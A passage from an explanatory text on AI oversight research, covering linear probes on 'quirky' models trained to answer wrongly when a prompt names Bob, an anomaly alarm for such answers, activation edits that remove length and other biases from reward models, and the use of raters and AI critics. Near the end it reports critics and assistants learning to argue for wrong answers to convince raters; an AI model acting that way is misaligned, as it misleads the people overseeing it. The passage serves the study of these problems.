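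Both experiments depended on a few correct labels for the kind of input that the supervisor had got wrong. If the workers had also labelled the medical test set, many of the model's mistakes would have counted as correct, and nobody would have had a reason to trace them. Jain and colleagues warn that a search that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none. The method also needs a lot of storage. For CoNLL, a fairly small corpus, saving the gradients for all the words takes about 9 gigabytes, and saving them for all possible phrases takes about 240.

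### Looking for the right answer inside the student

A student that gives its supervisor's wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. A linear probe, like those in the SciQ experiment, may be able to read the right answer from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models they had trained to make systematic errors.

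They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a consistent but wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. Bob's rule for addition accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained linear probes on the prompts that named Alice and applied them to the prompts that named Bob.

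A probe's success is measured by how often it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe gets 100%. On Bob's hardest questions, a probe trained on his own wrong labels averaged 53%. A probe trained and tested on correct labels for Alice's hard questions averaged 87%. The best method, trained only on Alice's easiest questions, reached 79%, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two averages. It closed 89% of the gap when the training questions weren't limited to easy ones.

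The method closed 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on school science questions. In the later layers, probes sometimes predicted what the model was about to answer rather than what was true, so the team used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as it did in the best layer.

Two of the methods can find a direction for truth without labels, by looking for a pattern that reverses when a statement is negated. A developer who distrusts the labels could therefore train these probes on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. However, training on all the questions reduced the share of the gap the probes closed from 54% to 15% in one case and 36% in the other.

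Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm to detect untrustworthy answers without correcting them. It records probe outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measures how unusual the outputs for a new question are. In 95% of comparisons, the best version ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's. The name itself may partly explain this result, since the alarm also scored 88% to 90% on two tasks where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

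The experiment gave probes an important advantage, because the same model had also learned correct answers for Alice and training encouraged it to retain them. An ordinary student of a biased supervisor gets only wrong labels for the inputs in question, and may never have learned the right answers or may lose them during training. A developer would also have to find trusted questions on which the model behaves as it does for Alice, and assume that it represents truth the same way elsewhere. More recently, *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposed training a second persona inside the model to report the model's knowledge, instead of reading the activations.

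Mallen and colleagues point out that probes can be useful even when they are no more accurate than the raters, if the probes make different errors from the raters.

### Removing a known bias from a reward model

Activations can also be edited. Fein and colleagues tried to remove particular biases from finished reward models without retraining them. For length, they collected pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, one short and one long. The average difference between the activations for the long and short versions gives a direction *p*, which they scale to length 1. For each new response with activations *h*, they then calculate

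*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

The product *p* · *h* measures how far the activations extend in the direction of length, and the formula subtracts that part. For example, in two dimensions, if length lies along the first axis, the activations (3, 4) become (0, 4). The reward model scores the response from what is left.

This worked fairly well for three biases. After the edit, all five reward models penalised doubtful wording less. They also became better at scoring direct answers higher where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they hadn't. To test the length bias, the team had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The remaining correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The reward models also gave higher scores to answers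 in certain positions in a list, and the edit significantly reduced this bias in three of the five.

Together, the three edits slightly lowered average accuracy on a standard test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But removing too much can destroy useful information. In a test of whether reward models prefer a statement of high confidence only when the answer is correct, the full edit doubled one model's score and cut another's by more than half. Choosing the right strength for an edit requires examples with known answers.

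The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce the reward models' preference for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also reducing their preference for agreeing with right ones or causing other harm. The assumption for length is simply that two equally correct solutions should get the same score, even if one is longer. No such rule holds for agreement, because agreeing is right when the user is right. The reward model seems to represent agreement and correctness in overlapping directions, so subtracting one removes part of the other.

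Someone also has to identify the bias before they can write the pairs. A developer who had never thought to test answer order would have had no direction to remove.

### Changing who labels, and what they know

Developers can change the source of the labels rather than the students, for example by recruiting raters with different biases. This helps most if each group's labels are kept separate. Suppose one group labels a kind of photograph wrongly and another labels it correctly. If developers mix the labels and 60% come from the first group, the students will all learn the wrong answer. Training a separate set of students on each group's labels will instead make the two sets disagree about every such photograph, and an expert can then decide which label is right.

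Comparing two groups of raters reveals only the errors they don't share. If each group is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the errors don't overlap, the groups disagree on 20% of the questions, and every error shows up as a disagreement. If half of the errors overlap, the groups disagree on only 10%, and both are wrong on another 5% that the comparison misses. In Chong's data, paid workers and experts disagreed on a fifth of the words, which shows how much a second group can uncover. But different raters may still make the same errors. The classifier trained on the activists' hate-speech labels showed a dialect gap too.

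A second option is to give the same raters more information, such as a critique that points out possible errors in a response. Mallen and colleagues cite early experiments with AI assistance for raters as promising, including Saunders and colleagues' 2022 work on model-written critiques. Even one relevant fact can change judgements considerably, as it did when Sap and colleagues told raters a tweet's likely dialect in their hate-speech study.

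Better labels don't always produce a better student. Suppose raters accept 80% of false claims of a certain kind. If a critic points out the problem in 30% of the cases they would have missed, they accept 56%. Most of the labels are still wrong, so a student that learns the most common answer will still accept every such claim. If the critic catches half of the missed cases, the raters accept only 40%, and the student learns to reject these claims.

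A critic can also mislead. If it is rewarded for convincing raters, it could learn to argue for wrong answers, as the assistants in Wen and colleagues' experiments did. A critic trained on the same labels as the assistant will tend to miss the same false claims. A critic is more likely to help if it can check claims against something the raters never saw, by running the program or looking up the source.
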